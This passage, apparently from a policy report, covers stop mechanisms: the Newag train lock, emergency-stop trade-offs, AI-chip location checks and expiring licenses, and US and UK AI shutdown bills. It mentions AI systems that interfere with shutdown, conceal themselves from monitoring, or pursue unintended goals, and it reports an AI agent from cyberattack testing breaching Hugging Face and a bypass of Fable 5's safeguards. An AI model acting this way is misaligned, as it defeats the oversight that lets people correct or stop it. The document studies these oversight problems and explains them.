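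Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings credible. Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings rather than the software, because modified software would have needed new certification. This did not work for 31WE-015, whose lock depends only on the date.

### Newag's denial and the lawsuit

Newag denies ever installing anything designed to cause failures or keep competitors from servicing its trains. Its *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) argues that the company had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. Newag also says that SPS took on the job without the necessary software license and hired hackers instead of buying the license. Railway Technology quotes Newag's president, Zbigniew Konieczek, suggesting that a competitor might have interfered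 with the software.

The evidence against Newag is stronger than the argument about motive, though that argument has some merit. An outsider who tampered with the trains would have had little reason to add the coordinates of independent workshops and make those workshops look incompetent. Woźniak also points out that the separate computer that runs the driver's display showed a copyright warning if a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same period as in the lock. Newag's technicians got locked trains running again, and when Woźniak asked how, the company answered only that they had restored the "integrity" of the systems.

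None of this shows who ordered the lock. A programmer might have added it for a manager without the board's knowledge. The source code's history or a copy of the software from an Impuls that only Newag had ever serviced would probably settle the matter.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw in July 2024 for defamation and copyright infringement. Newag demands almost 6 million złoty, or about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge rejected Newag's request to exclude the public.

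The copyright dispute depends on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, C-13/20, which allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag maintains that the railway never bought a license for the control software, so nobody had this right. It also argues that the researchers changed only a setting and corrected no error. To make this argument, Newag had to state that they had not installed modified software, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier suggestion that hackers might have caused the failures. Woźniak compares the argument to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine.

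There seems to be no published judgment yet. Newag (2026), the company's accounts for 2025, lists only land disputes in its section on court cases, but the suit may still be open. According to Newag, the competition office declined to open a case against it in 2022, and in October 2023 the Internal Security Agency asked prosecutors to look into the interference with the control systems.

If Dragon Sector is right, the trains contained a stop code that their owner did not know about and could not cancel. A condition such as 21 days without movement can also lock a train that is only waiting for a spare part. Newag's chronology lists two trains that developed faults in June 2022, before they went for inspection. Those faults would be consistent with such a lock if the trains had been parked for three weeks. An owner can guard against this with a purchase contract that requires the maker to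 list every condition that immobilizes the machine and to provide a way to release it without the maker's help.

### Missed stops and false stops

A stop that anyone can send is rarely missed but easily abused. A stop that needs a key is hard to abuse, but it can fail when the key has expired, the server is down or the person who sees the danger has no access. Which is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

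yearly cost = (emergencies × share missed × cost of a missed stop) + (false stops × cost of a false stop)

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. Each case has 50 real emergencies a year. The open stop misses 1% of them and the keyed stop 3%. A missed stop costs €20 million on the railway and €200,000 with the robots. The open signal causes 300 false stops a year on the railway, at €5,000 each, and allows one attack a year that stops an entire fleet of 1,000 walking robots. The keyed signal causes ten false stops a year in every case.

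| | Missed stops | False stops | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, open | €10 million | €1.5 million | €11.5 million |
| Railway, keyed | €30 million | €0.05 million | about €30 million |
| Robots that fall (€10,000 per false stop), open | €0.1 million | €10 million | €10.1 million |
| Robots that fall, keyed | €0.3 million | €0.1 million | €0.4 million |
| Robots that kneel (€100 per false stop), open | €0.1 million | €0.1 million | €0.2 million |
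| Robots that kneel, keyed | €0.3 million | €0.001 million | about €0.3 million |

On this imaginary railway, the open signal is much cheaper, even with 300 false stops a year. A key would be worth adding only if it raised the share of missed stops by less than about 0.15 percentage points. Poland's decision to keep radio-stop for so long was therefore defensible, although the calculation would change if an enemy could halt military transports at a critical moment.

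The choice of stop signal depends largely on how safely the machine stops. The keyed signal is far better for robots that fall over when they stop, but if the same robots can kneel down safely, a false stop does little harm and the open signal is again the better choice. The same trade-off applies to the stop functions that some people propose for AI chips and to legal shutdown orders for AI models.

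A designer can use different stop signals for different purposes. A red button on a robot's body can work without a key, because an attacker would have to walk up to each robot to press it. A radio command that halts the whole fleet should require a signature, ideally with a different key for each robot. The robots should also reject recordings of earlier valid commands.

Restarting can require stricter checks than stopping. For instance, a robot might accept a stop command signed with a key that expired last week, but restart only after someone with a current key approves it.

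Another possibility is to reverse the signal, so that the machine moves only while it keeps receiving signed permission and stops when the permission runs out. An attacker then cannot prevent a stop by jamming the radio, but jamming or any breakdown of the network causes a false stop.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these designs assume that a stopped machine is safe. This is usually true of a train, but a train that catches fire in a tunnel should leave the tunnel before it stops. On many newer trains, the driver can therefore override a passenger's emergency brake until the train is outside.

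A factory robot bolted to the floor normally stays where it is when the power goes off. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, allows two kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts the power to its motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, it uses the motors to bring itself to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt, and the standard does not accept it as an emergency stop.

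A two-legged robot needs a category 1 stop, in which it crouches or sits down within a second or two and then switches off. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the robot falls. Standing still is no solution either, because the motors have to stay on to keep the robot balanced, which is a category 2 stop.

Crouching requires working sensors, motor drivers and balance software, any of which may have caused the emergency. An intruder who controls the main computer could also block the maneuver. A small independent controller could therefore allow the robot a few seconds to crouch, then cut the power if it has not. The joints can be built to resist movement when the power is off, so that the robot sinks instead of toppling. It may still land on somebody, so the surest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot is tall.

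Safety standards are only beginning to cover this. The 2025 version of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life. ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that actively balance, including legged ones, has been in preparation since 2025. Until it is finished, makers have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is and convince their customers.

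Attackers also have a reason to misuse the stop function if it makes a robot fall. The Vision 60 robot dog had a flaw that let anyone on its Wi-Fi trigger the emergency stop, which would be a nuisance on level ground but dangerous on a staircase with people below. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A remote stop that lets a stranger make a robot fall would probably violate that requirement.

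## Location checks and off switches in AI chips

An emergency stop protects the people near a machine, so the owner usually wants it to work. Governments have also asked for chip functions that serve the state, which an owner may want to defeat. The United States tried to put such a function in telephones in the 1990s. Congress is now close to requiring exporters of AI chips to show that nobody has smuggled the chips to China, and some researchers would go further and make chips stop working unless somebody renews their permission to run.

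### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The government wanted companies and citizens to have strong encryption but also wanted the police to be able to listen with a court order, so the National Security Agency designed the chip with a back door. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy of that key.

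At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The sending chip encrypted this key with its own secret key and transmitted the result in a 128-bit field, together with its serial number. Police who had recorded the call could look up the serial number, obtain the two halves of the chip's secret key and decrypt the temporary key. A caller might try to send a useless field, so the receiving chip tested a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

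In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was far too short. Sixteen bits allow only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, values, so about one random field in 65,536 passes. With such a field, the two sides could use the government's encryption while the police unlocked only a meaningless number. Blaze needed 42 minutes on average to find one, which was too slow for starting a phone call but fast enough for email, which a related chip encrypted. A 32-bit check would have taken about five years to defeat at the same speed, but the field had no room for it, because the serial number took up 32 bits and the locked key 80.

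Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. Blaze's discovery helped the chip's own users to escape police eavesdropping, but it did not help strangers to eavesdrop. The stored keys posed a danger unrelated to the checksum, because a thief who stole both halves could have listened to everyone. Designers of controls for AI chips have to consider both owners who evade the controls and outsiders who take them over.

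### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

US export rules restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers get around these rules. A shell company legally imports the chips into a third country, such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Financial Times found that chips worth $1 billion had reached China this way within three months.

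In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee the opposite. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China but maintains that the company complied with the rules.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would have required location checks within 180 days of becoming law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring such checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study first.

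The bill also attracted attention in Beijing. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip it had designed for Chinese data centers to comply with US export rules. The regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator does not seem to have published any evidence that one exists. Transformer suggests that the American proposals had fed the suspicion. This is plausible, since buyers who read that US lawmakers want to track chips may suspect that chips are already being tracked.

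NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's chips contain any of the three and argued that no government should ever require them. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0. In November, Newsroom America summarized a report in MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had privately told Foster, the bill's sponsor, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an interest in saying this, but NVIDIA was by then offering customers a tool that estimates where a chip is, which supports his account.

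Since at least June 2026, supporters had been trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). An attempt to add a similar measure to the defense bill had failed in 2025, when NVIDIA lobbied against it with the White House's support. This time Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the defense bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

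### What the bill requires and what it leaves out

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out the requirements in late June. Negotiators may have changed details since then, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the December package in similar terms.

The amendment gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose rules and one year to make them final. From then on, every covered chip that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country must have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that the department names. Four kinds of mechanism count:

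- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be
- regular statements, from an American company or another organization the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- a location check in which the chip answers a trusted server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

A location check is therefore only one option under the June text, because the department could decide that audits are enough for some buyers or regions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, went further and said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

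The department may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and may require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm. Such a record would help investigators, but foreign spies would also want it because it would show where America's customers keep their AI chips.

The amendment covers chips and computers for data centers. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centers, so the Jetson computer in a walking robot would not need a location check. It also does not apply to chips in the United States or to foundries that only manufacture other companies' designs.

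The text also says that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder the chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only within certain areas. The lock on the Polish trains did the reverse, stopping them from working within certain areas.) Nor does it direct the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would meaningfully weaken the chip's cybersecurity.

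This wording would not require the department to demand a kill switch, but it would not forbid it from doing so, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Two years after the bill becomes law, the department would have to study improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could then make some of them compulsory. A foreign buyer who worries about future off switches can point to these clauses. An American official can reply that the bill defines the mechanisms by their ability to detect diversion, which does not require disabling a chip.

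The department can waive the requirements only if they unduly burden US competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and its other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Some critics think the bill is too soft. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest data center could borrow chips for the day of the visit or move incriminating equipment out. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the one-year deadline. The March version of the bill called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version calls for it only as far as it is consistent with the department's recommendations, so the law's effect would depend heavily on those recommendations.

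### How signal delay limits distance

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has bought 1,000 GPUs, and a trusted computer, called a landmark server, stands in Singapore. The server sends a new random number to one of the GPUs. The GPU signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

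greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In empty space, light covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the GPU can be no more than 1,500 km away. In glass fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of about 1,000 km. A careful inspector would use the 1,500 km limit, because some radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light in empty space.

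A circle with a radius of 1,500 km around Singapore contains all of peninsular Malaysia and no part of mainland China. A signal from Singapore to a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back, or 26 through fiber.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so cheating can only make a GPU seem farther away. Leaving a computer in Malaysia to forward the question to a GPU in China and return the answer does not help a smuggler, because the detour takes time. The GPU cannot prepare its answers in advance either, because it has not yet received the random number.

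Unintentional delays are a bigger problem. Cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment delays messages, and the GPU needs time to compute a signature. If these add 8 milliseconds, the limit rises by 1,200 km, so even for a GPU next door to the server, the measurement would show only that it is within 1,200 km. Every reply gives a valid upper limit, so the server can repeat the measurement many times and use the fastest reply.

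The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. Servers in several places can narrow the area, but each has to be close enough to the GPU to give a useful limit.

Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, that a worldwide location-checking system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the chips. The necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 used servers that Google already rents out, so the real cost could be lower. Satellite navigation could not replace this system because its signals barely penetrate data centers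 and are easy to forge.

### What the reply does not prove

A timed reply shows only that something holding the GPU's secret key is nearby. The check works if the key exists only in that GPU and nobody can copy it. An owner who extracts the key can put it into a cheap computer in Malaysia, send the GPU to China and still pass every location check. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's attestation keys is a reason to take this risk seriously.

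The check can still be useful if extracting a key is slow. When every GPU has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs has to extract 10,000 keys, which would take one laboratory more than 27 years at one key a day. A method that works in minutes, or a single stolen key that lets the smuggler create new identities, would defeat the system.

The landmark servers must also be trustworthy. Someone who controls a server can report a false time, and someone who steals its key can pretend to be the server. Using several servers run by different operators reduces these risks.

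A smuggler can also disconnect the GPU, so that the server receives no reply. That is suspicious, but the data center could also have a network fault or have thrown the GPU away. The check cannot stop the GPU, so the GPU keeps working in China. Investigators can still tell from the missing reply which buyer to visit, and NVIDIA can refuse that buyer's next order. This probably works well against a company that wants to keep buying chips for years, but badly against a shell company that plans to vanish after one shipment.

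A chip's location does not show who is using it, either. A Chinese company can use a rented GPU in Malaysia over the internet. Separate Commerce Department rules on such remote access, issued in November 2026, require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

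### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data centers and stressed that it was optional. Customers install a program that reports the temperature, power use, errors and configuration of their GPUs but cannot change how the GPUs work. TechSpot noted that NVIDIA could use the program to detect a GPU in a forbidden location but could not switch it off.

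The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, also uses attestation to check every day whether a GPU is genuine. According to NVIDIA, the check works on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100. The program's source code is public, so customers can verify what it sends.

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates locations partly from communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites. A salesman for one of its partners in Malaysia told Martin that the new US licensing rules burden honest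 customers, but that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped them get chips.

### Operating licenses that expire

A remote kill switch is of limited use against smugglers, because they can block the message that triggers it. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a reader named David Leppik made this point about remote management in general, writing that in a server farm that blocks outside connections, such a function either does nothing or disables the chip entirely.

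An expiring license makes a GPU stop running AI programs unless its owner renews the license. The license is a signed file from the maker or a regulator that permits the GPU to work for, say, 30 days. It contains the GPU's serial number, so it doesn't work on any other GPU. The firmware verifies the signature, counts down the time and blocks AI programs when the license runs out. To get a new file, the owner has to show, for example, that the GPU is still in Malaysia. The GPU doesn't need a network connection, because an employee can carry the file in on a memory stick. If smugglers take the GPU to China, it works for at most another 30 days.

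In *Part II*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think firmware could add such a function to existing AI chips. They warn that some chips are vulnerable to voltage glitching, an attack that worked on Tesla's computers. An owner could use it to install firmware that never checks for a license. The chip also needs a reliable clock or a counter that the owner cannot reset.

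A license system gives attackers three new targets. An attacker who steals the signing key can write licenses for any number of smuggled GPUs. One who shuts down the licensing server can prevent renewals, so honest customers' GPUs will stop as their licenses run out. One who controls the firmware path, meaning the keys and steps used to install new firmware on the GPU, can remove the check or make it reject every license at once.

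The attack on the server most resembles a kill switch. If 100,000 GPUs have 30-day licenses that expire on different days, and their owners renew at the last moment, a three-day server failure stops about 10,000 of them. If the owners renew ten days early, the same failure stops none. A longer license makes a failure less dangerous but gives smugglers more time. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would probably prefer a license of several months, while an official who wants to stop smuggling would prefer a week.

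### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne also propose a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would let an AI developer prove facts about its computing without revealing how its models work. For example, several countries might agree to limit the computation used to train any one model. None would let foreign inspectors read its code, but each might accept a device that counts the calculations and reports only whether the total is within the limit.

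The design has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor sits next to the AI chip, observes what the chip does and applies the agreed rules. In one version, all data between the chip and its neighbors pass through this processor, so it can block a forbidden task without relying on the chip's own reports. The enclosure surrounds both chip and processor and reveals attempts to open it.

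For promises about the past, the enclosure only needs to show traces of tampering that an inspector can find later. That isn't enough for promises about the future, because a government might break open the enclosures and keep using the chips. For these promises, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the AI chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys. A false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip. With 100,000 chips and one false alarm per 1,000 chips each year, an operator would lose 100 chips a year, and an attacker who learned how to cause false alarms could destroy many more.

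Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, but building it into new chips takes longer. They estimate one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if engineers had begun when the report appeared in April 2025, the built-in version would not have been in general use before the end of 2028. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster, but an owner could disconnect it more easily.

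The word "flexible" refers to the ability to update the rules, which the designers want because nobody knows which rules will make sense in ten years. This makes the update path the most valuable target. Petrie and Aarne mention that an update could even change the rules for approving later updates, so an attacker who got one malicious update approved could take sole control of all later ones.

| Design | New targets | Worst result of a successful attack |
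|---|---|---|
| Location check by delay | Chip keys, landmark servers, the record of locations | Hidden smuggling, false accusations, leaked customer data |
| Expiring license | License-signing key, licensing server, firmware path | Unlimited licenses for smugglers, or many chips stop |
| flexHEG | Keys for approving updates, guarantee processor, enclosure | False guarantees, secret surveillance, or permanent damage to many chips |

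### Safeguards against misuse

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough organizations, named in advance, have approved it. These might be the chip's maker, its owner and several governments. A thief would then have to steal several keys, and no single government could order a malicious change. Uptane uses the same principle for car software.

The principle needs care with expiring licenses, because a chip stops if its renewal isn't signed. If five organizations all had to sign every renewal, any one of them could stop the chip by refusing. If any three of the five were enough, a thief would need three keys, and three organizations would have to refuse before the chip stopped. Makers could also require more signatures for a firmware change than for a routine renewal.

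Another safeguard is an open design. Petrie and Aarne argue that outsiders must be able to examine the system to be confident that it contains no secret surveillance or deliberate flaws. This is easiest if the guarantee processor is a small separate part, because NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the design of an entire GPU. But as with OpenTitan, buyers would still need evidence that their chips match the published design.

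The best protection is probably to let each function do only what it needs to do. A location check needs a key that can sign replies to landmark servers, but that key should not be able to approve firmware. The program that reports the location does not need permission to change settings. If a license expires, the firmware could limit the connections between GPUs instead of shutting the GPUs down, so that a customer could no longer train a large model but a hospital could keep reading scans. The chips would be less valuable to smugglers, and an attacker who took over the licensing server would do less harm.

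### Does NVIDIA's argument apply to location checks?

NVIDIA makes a strong case against kill switches in its post. A function that can stop millions of GPUs attracts attackers, and the owner cannot remove it if it is in the hardware. NVIDIA's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a false stop may injure people. The post compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. The same objection applies to an expiring license, which stops the GPU even without an outside signal.

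Critics reply that a location check is neither secret nor able to stop a GPU, the two properties that NVIDIA warns about. Transformer points out that the check requires no back door or kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act does not demand either. Congress debated the check in public, and the check has no command that could stop a GPU. The GPU answers a question about its identity, and the check measures the delay. An attacker who took over a landmark server could lie about the GPU's location but could not turn the GPU off.

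The reply is convincing for a check this narrow, and NVIDIA's example of the Clipper chip does not weaken it much. The Clipper chip depended on a store of secret keys that the government could use to decrypt private calls, while a location check needs no copy of the GPU's secret key outside the GPU. Clipper's users could also evade the control. This parallel is closer, and it is a reason to doubt that a location check will catch every smuggler, but it does not show that the check endangers honest customers.

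In its post, NVIDIA accepts functions such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. A compulsory location check does not meet those conditions. Neither does Fleet Intelligence, now that foreign neoclouds have to use it, though NVIDIA can still say that its customers know about the tool and can read its code. The company has in effect accepted that it may require customers to report where their GPUs are, as long as the tool cannot interfere with the GPUs.

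The rest of the argument is mostly about trust. A bank in Jakarta may not want the US government to know where its computers are, even if nobody can switch them off. It may also fear that a later law will add an off switch to the tracking system. Such buyers could turn to Huawei, whose chips were well behind NVIDIA's when Transformer assessed them in 2025. It is uncertain how many customers would leave, and NVIDIA has a financial reason to give a high estimate.

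The fear that AI chips will later get an off switch is reasonable, but a location check adds less to that risk than one might expect. NVIDIA already signs the firmware of its GPUs, so it could write a version that stops them even without a location check. The main obstacle is that a data center's staff normally decide when to install new firmware. A rule that forced them to accept updates automatically would therefore bring NVIDIA much closer to having a kill switch than a rule that makes GPUs answer a server to check their location. A government that wants to stop an AI model on its own territory doesn't need any function in the chip, because it can order the company that runs the model to shut it down.

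## The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to order the American AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

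*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a set of rules in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What the bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions within 90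 days and then every year.

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, the computation that produces a model's answers
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the system down

The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also describes throttling, or slowing a system down, as a requirement. The bill text only requires CISA to consider throttling, together with milder steps such as disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

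The Secretary could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A covered incident is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during testing do not count.

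A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance through an audit or inspection. Companies must also report every covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The fine for breaking the rules is up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model would lose about 15 days' revenue for each day of defiance. One that earns $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than stopping. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order.

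By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's bill tracker entry *AI Kill Switch Act*. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, somebody will have to reintroduce it, and Lieu will be in a better position to push for it because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

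### The breach that prompted it

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent had run on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July and cited the breach as a reason for it.

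The bill would probably not have covered this breach, because the breach began during a test and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast also points out that OpenAI had not released one of the models, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would also have a good argument that the exclusion applies. Congress could close this gap by ending the exclusion once a test reaches computers whose owners have not agreed to it.

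The sponsors' other example is the order against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department issued after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As far as is known, none of the bill's four kinds of incident had occurred, so the Department of Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown under the bill. The Commerce Department could issue such an order again, because the bill does not change its export powers.

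### The British proposal

Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, has proposed a power that goes further in some respects. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let the government authorize a minister to shut down an AI system or a whole data center. The minister could act before anyone was harmed, but would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The amendment also has no threshold for revenue or training costs.

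A data center usually holds the computers of many customers, so closing one could also cut off a bank or a hospital that had nothing to do with the emergency. But closing the whole center would let the minister act without knowing which servers the AI system was running on.

The British text explains in more detail than the American one how an order would work. It calls for secure communication channels, regular emergency exercises and a review before the data center restarts. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could award compensation in some cases. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, and it does not mention compensation or how a company can tell that an order is genuine.

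Sobel argued in the House of Commons on 2 June that the country lacks "the sovereign capability to pull the plug" in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His amendment would supply only part of that capability, because a British minister can't shut down a data center in Virginia, even if a British hospital uses a model that runs there.

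As of 3 June, the Commons had not considered the amendment. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

### From the official to the servers

Researchers who proposed remote off switches for AI chips in 2024 warned that criminals might try to take them over, according to Slashdot. The same danger exists when people relay a shutdown order. Under the American bill, an official sends the order to a company, which passes it to the operator, the team or cloud provider that runs the servers. The operator enters a command, and a confirmation goes back to the official.

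| Link | Forged | Blocked | Leaked | Misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official to company | An impostor sends a false order | Phones or email are down | Traders or attackers learn of the order early | An official punishes a critic |
| Company to operator | An intruder uses a manager's account | The person in charge is asleep or refuses | An employee warns a favored customer | A manager cuts off a customer over a private dispute |
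| Operator to servers | A thief uses an administrator's key | The control system fails or misses some servers | A list of servers shows where the model runs | An administrator stops more than the order covers |
| Confirmation to official | The company reports a stop that did not happen | Records are missing | An audit report exposes weaknesses in the switch | An official searches the preserved records for something else |

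A forged order is dangerous because the bill gives companies strong reasons to obey quickly. A company that defies an order can be fined up to $20 million a day, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who receives a convincing call at 3 a.m. may decide it is safer to comply. However, the bill requires action only "as soon as practicable" and counts good faith in a company's favor when setting a fine, so an hour spent verifying an order would be easy to defend. CISA's rules should state explicitly that such a delay is acceptable.

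A shutdown order is most likely to be blocked in the kind of emergency the power exists for. If an attack has disabled a region's phone and email services, the department may be unable to reach the company, or the company may be unable to verify the message.

There is already some evidence of officials misusing their power over AI companies. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. This is a good reason to design the shutdown power on the assumption that companies may not trust the officials who use it, though it does not show that the Department of Homeland Security would misuse that power.

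The smaller controls could be easier to misuse than a full shutdown. A shutdown of a model with millions of users would be widely known within minutes, but if an official had a single newspaper's account suspended, perhaps only the newspaper would notice. The bill allows such an order only if it is proportionate and follows a covered incident, but the company would have to keep the necessary controls ready at all times.

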